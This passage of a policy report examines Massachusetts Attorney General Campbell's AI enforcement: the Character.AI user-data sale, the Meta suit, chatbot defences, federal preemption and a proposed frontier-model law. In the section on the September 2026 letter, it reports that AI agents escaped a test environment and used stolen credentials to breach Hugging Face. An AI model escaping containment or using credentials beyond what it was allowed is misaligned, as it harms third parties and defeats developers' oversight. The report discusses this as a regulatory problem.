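The judge, Brendan Shannon, at first only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman. After the states pressed the point, the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, appointed one on 18 November. But Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's draft sale contract included none of the states' nine conditions.

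In mid-November Character.AI chose an opening bidder for its app and user data, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day and did not name its investors. A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected that the deal would not require the buyer to keep Character.AI's privacy promises or delete a user's data on request, and would let it resell the data, according to *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), from the Illinois Attorney General's Office. They wanted any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

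Massachusetts is not on the Illinois office's list of the 42. The reason is unclear, since Campbell had signed the October notice. She may have relied on the rights that the notice reserved, but on the public record her part in the bankruptcy is smaller than that of the states that fought the sale.

The judge approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder on 24 November, after the company disclosed that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind it. Smirks and Pangs then won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a separate licence to some of the technology for $20 million.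 The court still has to approve both deals at a hearing due on 7 and 8 December 2026.

The company also announced that no accounts or data of users under 18 would go to Smirks and Pangs. This partly meets what the states wanted, but it depends on the company knowing which users are children. By March 2025 Americans had created about 21.6 million accounts, 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18. The states argue that Character.AI did not check ages adequately from 2022 to 2025 and so probably recorded many children as adults. If, hypothetically, one in 20 of the other 19.5 million accounts belonged to a child, the exclusion would miss about 975,000 children's accounts.

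The exclusion also may not cover the AI models, which are part of the sale. Character.AI has acknowledged training them on users' conversations, and Jones points out that deleting a chat does not remove its influence from a model. The states cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy models as well as data. In 2022, for example, the operators of Kurbo, a weight-loss programme, had to destroy algorithms built on information from children under 13. Those orders are useful precedents for a remedy, but they came from enforcement cases against the companies, and a bankruptcy judge reviewing a sale may not want to go as far.

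### The suit against Meta

Campbell sued Meta in a Massachusetts court in October 2023. Her office alleged that Meta had designed Instagram to keep young people using it compulsively, through features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and frequent notifications, and had misled the public about its safety. The state argued that the design was unfair and the statements deceptive under Chapter 93A.

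Meta relied on Section 230, the federal provision that shields online services from liability for what others post. It argued that features such as infinite scroll are ways of presenting users' posts, so a claim about them is a claim about publishing. The state replied that it was suing over Meta's own tools and statements, and that infinite scroll would have the same effect whatever the posts contained. A trial judge accepted the state's distinction in October 2024 and let the case continue. Meta's appeal to the Supreme Judicial Court, which heard the case in December 2025, did not end the suit.

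Meta also compared its design choices to a newspaper's choice of front-page stories, which the constitutional right to free speech protects. Law360's *Meta's Newspaper Analogy Doesn't Sway Instagram Judge* reported that the judge was sceptical. The analogy fits the ranking of posts, which at least involves selecting content, better than it fits a notification at midnight. Law360's *Meta Set For 2027 Trial In Mass. Social Media Addiction Case* reported that the case was set for trial in May 2027, before a judge without a jury.

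In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $17.1 billion to states across the country. Massachusetts is to receive at least $366 million (CBS News, *Massachusetts to receive $366M in Meta settlement*) and could receive up to $516 million (Smith and Lisinski, 2026, *$17 billion Meta settlement lands in hotbed of debate over social media*). The lower figure is about 146 times what Earnest paid. It equals the maximum Chapter 93A penalty for 73,200 violations, a number that a court could have reached quickly by counting each young user as one violation.

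The agreement also changes Instagram and Facebook for teenagers. Smith and Lisinski reported that Campbell and state legislators were eager to extend age restrictions to other platforms. The settlement binds only Meta, so a company that makes companion chatbots would face those restrictions only through a new law or a separate case against it.

The settlement also left open the main legal question, whether designing an app for compulsive use is unfair under Chapter 93A. The state had not proved this at trial, but its claim about software design had survived Meta's attempts to have it dismissed, which probably contributed to the size of the settlement.

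### Would the same claims work against a chatbot?

Section 230 should be less of an obstacle in a chatbot case. It prevents courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, and it counts anyone who helped create the information as a provider. Users write the posts on Instagram, but a chatbot's developer builds and runs the model that composes each reply, so it is hard to argue that the reply came entirely from someone else. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, when he said that AI-generated content goes beyond choosing among other people's material. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked the judge in the Garcia case to dismiss the claims.

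The defence could still succeed in some cases. Users write the descriptions of many characters on Character.AI, and they steer conversations with their own messages. A company could argue that a user supplied the harmful content, especially if the chatbot only repeated it. That argument is much weaker if a character introduced sexual content into a conversation with a child.

Free speech is a more serious defence. In the Garcia case, the company argued that people have a right to receive a chatbot's words, whether or not a human wrote them. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case continue and was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech, but she allowed the company to invoke its users' rights. The parties settled, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

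The two defences partly conflict. A company that invokes Section 230 has to say that the content is someone else's, but its own free speech claim is stronger if the content is its own. A federal appeals court ruled against TikTok on this ground in 2024, holding that if the app's recommendations are TikTok's own expression, Section 230 does not protect them.

Even so, a chatbot maker would have a better free-speech argument than Meta did. Meta can switch off autoplay without changing any posts, but making a chatbot less sycophantic means changing its responses, so a court order to do so looks a lot like regulation of content. Campbell would have a stronger case if she asked for age checks, time limits or referrals to crisis services.

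The strength of a claim also depends on the subject of the conversation. The Supreme Court has let states restrict the sale of sexual material to minors since *Ginsberg v. New York* in 1968, but in 2011 it refused to let them do the same for violent video games. Claims about sexualised talk with children, which the August letter addressed, therefore look stronger than claims about flattery or false beliefs, which the December letter led by Campbell addressed.

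Causation would probably be less of an obstacle for Campbell than for bereaved parents. A family that sues over a suicide has to prove that the chatbot helped to cause it, and the company can point to illness, trouble at school or anything else in the child's life. Under Chapter 93A, the attorney general can seek an injunction and penalties without proving that a particular person suffered harm, although she would need to show losses to get money back for customers. Causation would still matter, because courts consider whether a practice causes substantial injury when deciding whether it is unfair. A handful of tragedies among more than 20 million monthly users would not show how often a chatbot does harm, or whether its users would have been safer without it.

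Companies also rely on disclaimers. According to the law firm Dechert, Character Technologies argues that a user who has been told a conversation is fiction cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. This argument is convincing for an adult chatting with a cartoon pirate, but less so for a character that poses as a therapist. Jones recounted that when two consumer groups tested one such character, it promised that anything they shared would stay "just between you and me". Under the Massachusetts regulation on misrepresentation, the question would be whether the claim could deceive people, and a child may well believe the character over the disclaimer.

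Campbell's strongest claim would be about what a company tells parents about safety. Section 230 does not cover a company's own advertising, the Constitution does not protect false advertising, and a disclaimer about fictional characters does not apply to such advertising. She would still have to prove that the statements were misleading. In New York, a bill that passed the state Senate in May 2026 would stop chatbot operators from escaping liability under it with a disclaimer that users are talking to a machine.

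## Opposition to federal limits on state AI law

Campbell's cases against lenders and chatbot makers depend on states being free to enforce their own laws against companies that use AI. Republicans in Congress twice tried to restrict that freedom in 2025, and Campbell joined other attorneys general in opposing them. By September 2026 she was also asking Congress for new federal rules on AI, and the Massachusetts Senate had voted to give her office a large role in supervising the most advanced models.

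### The moratorium proposals of 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state enforcement of AI laws to their budget bill. Forty attorneys general, apparently including Campbell, wrote to Congress to oppose it, but the House passed the bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband money, then agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican critic of the idea, to shorten it to five years. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal, and on 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, since Cruz himself voted for removal after the deal collapsed.

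Supporters tried again that autumn. On 18 November President Trump called for "one Federal Standard", and House Republicans were reportedly considering a similar ban in the annual defence bill, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). A week later 36 attorneys general, from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, wrote to congressional leaders. New Hampshire, New York, North Carolina and Utah led the letter, and the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* lists Massachusetts among the signatories. Republicans from Idaho, Tennessee and Louisiana also signed.

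In its letter, the coalition warned of "disastrous consequences" if AI went unregulated, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). Campbell's signature shows that she opposed a ban on state AI laws, but not which of the coalition's arguments mattered most to her. Congress left preemption out of the defence bill, according to *Senator Markey Statement on Trump Announcing Executive Order* (2025), published by Senator Edward Markey's office.

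### Would the moratorium have stopped a Chapter 93A case?

The attorneys general argued that a ban would prevent them from enforcing their current laws, according to Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban*. This was the most important claim in the dispute for Campbell, because most of the laws she uses don't mention AI. The May 2025 text only partly supports this claim.

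*Massachusetts Legislators Announce Opposition to Federal AI Regulation Moratorium* (2025), from Senator Mike Moore's office, quoted the moratorium as covering "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. The House bill exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy, provisions that carried criminal penalties, and requirements imposed by federal law. It also exempted requirements under a "generally applicable law", as long as that law treated AI "in the same manner" as other models and systems with "comparable functions". Unless an exception applied, a state could not impose duties concerning AI design, performance, data handling, documentation or civil liability.

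Kelley Drye's *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort* concluded that the drafters did not appear to be targeting neutral laws that affect AI and other systems alike. Chapter 93A is such a law on its face. But whether the exception applied depended on the particular requirement, so Campbell could have kept some claims and lost others.

The moratorium would probably not block a false advertising claim, such as a Chapter 93A suit by Campbell against the hypothetical seller of the "free from bias" hiring tool. The act would restrict only what the firm may say about its product, so it is doubtful that the moratorium would apply. If it did, the exception for general laws would probably protect the claim, because the same untested promise about a paper questionnaire would be just as deceptive. The firm might have a stronger argument against the remedy if Campbell asked a judge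 to order yearly bias tests, which the firm could call a performance requirement aimed at AI.

A biased lending model is a harder case. The House bill defined an automated decision system to include any process derived from statistical modelling or data analytics that produces a score to influence or replace a human decision. This definition is broad enough to cover even Earnest's original scorecard. Campbell's claims in that case concerned inaccurate notices and the racial effects of a college's default rate.

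The claim over the notices would have survived because it enforces a requirement of federal law. In 2025 Campbell could have made the same argument about disparate impact, but since Regulation B changed in July 2026, she would have to rely on Chapter 93A and the exception for general laws.

The lender could then argue that a court had no non-AI system to compare with its model. The exception compared AI with other "models and systems" that do similar work, but the bill defined automated decision systems so broadly that the term covered almost any modern method of scoring borrowers. Campbell could answer that Chapter 93A governs lending, and that a loan officer who applied the same rule by hand would be just as liable. Her answer fits the purpose of the exception better, but the wording gave the lender a real chance of winning.

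Campbell would probably have had more trouble securing terms like those Earnest accepted. Earnest's settlement required an inventory of models and annual fair-lending tests, which are documentation and performance requirements on its algorithms. A court might have let Campbell collect a penalty over a biased model but refused to order such terms. A claim that a chatbot flatters its users too much would have met the same objection, since the remedy is a change in design. The moratorium would also have stopped Campbell from enforcing any new regulation written only for AI.

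Existing laws aimed at AI were at greater risk than Chapter 93A. Massachusetts legislators questioned whether the state could keep enforcing its law against intimate deepfakes. The exception for criminal penalties probably covered that law, but it would not have covered a civil law about AI.

The short-lived deal between Cruz and Blackburn would have restricted Campbell less. Its text listed laws on unfair or deceptive practices among the general laws that states could still enforce, provided they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Companies would have disputed that wording too, and even if Campbell won every dispute, each would take time. Meta's argument that Section 230 barred her Instagram case was still before the state's highest court more than two years after she sued.

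### The executive order of December 2025

With Congress unwilling to act, Trump signed an executive order, Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, on 11 December 2025. The order directed the US Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and it tied some federal funding to the content of those laws, according to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025). It also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws for scrutiny and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump Attempts to Preempt State AI Regulation Through Executive Order* (2025).

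A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Preemption has to come from the Constitution, an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation made under such an act. *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) therefore advised businesses that the order did not itself change their obligations under state law. The order instead threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal funding. Chapter 93A would be awkward for the Justice Department to challenge in such a lawsuit because it is a consumer law that also covers used cars and hidden fees.

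The order's instruction to the Federal Trade Commission could matter more in Massachusetts. It called for a policy statement explaining when federal law preempts state laws that require AI models to behave deceptively. The instruction partly targeted state rules against algorithmic discrimination, which, according to the order, push models toward false results. A lender could similarly argue that removing an accurate predictor of default to narrow a racial gap makes its model less truthful. Campbell would have to answer that argument because, under Chapter 93A, state courts are supposed to be guided by the commission's interpretations.

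Campbell would have good answers. A policy statement does not bind a state court the way a regulation might, and a lender does not deceive anyone merely by leaving a variable out of its internal score. Her claim about inaccurate notices would be unaffected, since it would require the lender to tell applicants the truth.

Campbell does not appear to have published a response to the order. North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, said the next day that the order "gets the sequence backward" by blocking state protections in the hope that Congress might act later (North Carolina Department of Justice, *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Statement on AI Executive Order*, 2025). A week after the signing, Massachusetts legislators wrote to Campbell, Governor Maura Healey and the state's members of Congress, urging them to fight the order (Office of Senator Mike Moore, *Massachusetts Legislators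 Announce Opposition to AI Regulation Moratorium Order*, 2025).

### The arguments over a single federal standard

Insurance Journal reported that OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have asked for national AI standards instead of 50 different sets of state rules. Their argument is strongest for rules about how developers build and test a model. A company usually offers the same model everywhere, so one state's design rule can in practice affect the whole country, including people who had no vote on it. If two states require incompatible designs, the company may have to make two versions or leave one of the states.

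The argument is much weaker for Chapter 93A. Every state already has a consumer protection law, and companies that sell nationally have long dealt with the differences. A company that stops making false claims about its AI will satisfy all of those laws on that point. Disparate impact is a better example of conflict, because a lender can now follow Regulation B and still face a claim in Massachusetts.

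Supporters of preemption also worry about small firms, because a company with ten employees has to pay for roughly the same legal research as one with ten thousand but has fewer sales to spread the cost over. This complaint is fair, and it applies to vague general laws as well as new ones. But lawmakers can exempt small firms from a new statute without forbidding every state to regulate.

The Trump administration also argues that state regulation hinders the United States in competing with China, according to Mondaq's *The Federal AI Preemption Push*. This could be true of a rule that delays new models or diverts researchers into paperwork, but it is hard to see how it applies to a requirement that refusal letters be accurate or a ban on sexualised conversations with children.

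The attorneys general replied first that Congress had offered nothing to replace the state laws it wanted to suspend. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Potential Ban* (2025) called state law the "primary line of defense" while Congress has not acted. This was their best argument against the moratorium, which would have removed protections for years whether or not Congress wrote new ones. It would be much weaker against a federal law with serious protections.

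They also said that states act faster. Massachusetts, for example, passed a law on sharing intimate images without consent almost a year before Congress passed the similar Take It Down Act, according to Senator Moore's office. Speed is less of an advantage when legislators do not yet understand the technology, although one state's mistake does less damage than a national one and is easier to reverse.

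Finally, the coalition pointed to harms that had already happened, including scams and inappropriate conversations with children. These harms are good reasons to keep enforcing general laws. By 2026, however, much of the debate had moved to state rules for disasters that have not occurred, which these harms do less to justify.

### The September 2026 letter

On 23 September 2026 Campbell and 25 other attorneys general asked Congress to regulate the AI industry immediately. *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists Massachusetts as a signatory. New York's Letitia James led the group, according to *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026). The group was smaller than the coalitions of 2025 and had far fewer Republicans.

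The letter's main example was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July, and within a week OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents were responsible. The agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break in. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their agents had also reached the open internet and taken harmful actions. The coalition blamed reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for reaching its goal and can therefore teach it to take reckless shortcuts.

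Chapter 93A is poorly suited to such incidents. Nobody had sold Hugging Face a defective product or deceived it in an advertisement, and a state investigator might never learn of an escape that the developer kept quiet. The attorneys general instead asked for expert federal oversight of safety testing, public findings after incidents, and safety decisions made by people free from profit pressure. They also asked for international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence.

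They still opposed preemption, writing that any federal law should leave state laws in place and let state officials enforce the federal rules. Campbell had therefore come to support a national standard, but as a minimum that states could exceed. By requesting uniform incident response, they also accepted that 50 separate investigations of one escaped agent would make little sense, which is a concession to the companies.

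Governor Healey called for federal AI regulation in the same month, according to NewBostonPost's *Maura Healey Calls For Federal AI Guardrails ‘Before It’s Too Late’* (2026). The Massachusetts Senate had already decided not to wait for federal rules.

### The Massachusetts proposal for frontier models

On 24 July 2026 the state Senate passed a $575.4 million economic development bill that included AI regulations, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The regulations would form a new Chapter 93M. The committee's text, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3178* (2026), applies to frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

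The chapter covers catastrophic risk, which Ryan described as the potential to kill or seriously injure at least 50 people, or to cause $1 billion or more in property damage. The text limits it to certain causes, such as a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. A biased lending model or a sycophantic chatbot would normally fall outside the chapter, so Campbell would still have to pursue those cases through general law.

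Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. An amendment in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) added a public risk report every 180 days, a yearly compliance audit and, most unusually, an independent evaluation at least every 120 days. Evaluators would get access to the developer's most capable models, assess the danger themselves and say publicly whether they disagreed with the developer's own report. Ryan noted that the state could not use their findings to halt AI development.

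The Attorney General would have more to do under this chapter than anyone else in state government. Developers would report critical safety incidents to her office within 15 days, and large ones would also send regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Her office would set standards for evaluators, look into licensing them, and recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The yearly review matters because better training methods can produce a dangerous model with less computing power than the fixed threshold.

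Under Chapter 93M, only the Attorney General could sue for civil penalties, which would be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The usual maximum under Chapter 93A is $5,000 per violation. The two laws would also overlap on false statements. Chapter 93M would forbid materially misleading claims about catastrophic risk, even if no customer relied on them, but would excuse claims the developer made reasonably and in good faith.

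The penalty clause covers missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a developer's own framework. However, it does not clearly cover a developer that never hires an evaluator, because the amendment introduced the evaluations without listing failure to get one as a violation. Campbell could argue that such a developer had failed to publish a required link to the evaluator's report, but the Senate could settle the point by adding a line to the clause.

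Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", and it wants stricter state rules while there is no federal standard. Google and OpenAI opposed the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI told Ryan that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that might protect people from the attacks lawmakers fear. It wants states to copy Illinois, which requires an annual audit, mainly of whether a company follows its own safety guidelines. Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to a car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart every few months.

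OpenAI is right that the evaluations would be more intrusive, and giving outsiders access to unreleased models is a security risk, although developers could require them to work on site. The claim about delay is less convincing because nothing in the text makes a developer wait for an evaluator's approval before releasing a model. A company might choose to wait because it feared a bad public report, but much of the purpose of the evaluations is to give developers a reason for caution.

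The proposal also partly addresses the complaint about duplicated rules. If a federal law or guidance document sets equally strict requirements for reporting incidents, the Attorney General must designate it, and a developer can then comply with the state's reporting rules by following the federal ones. This option does not cover the evaluations, so OpenAI's objection to differing state requirements still applies to them.

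Campbell's position on Chapter 93M is unclear. The proposal fits the September letter's call for independent expertise and continued state authority, but she could support both ideas and still doubt her office has the staff to oversee evaluators of frontier models.

She may not have to decide soon. The House passed its version of the bill 148 to 2 on 8 July, without rules for frontier models, and the two chambers appointed negotiators on 30 July (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). In November the House majority leader, Michael Moran, said he did not expect the legislature to finish all 13 bills still outstanding (Lisinski, 2026, *Lower your expectations*). The economic development bill was still in negotiations on 3 December. If the chambers do not agree on it by 5 January 2027, it will expire and legislators will have to start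 again.
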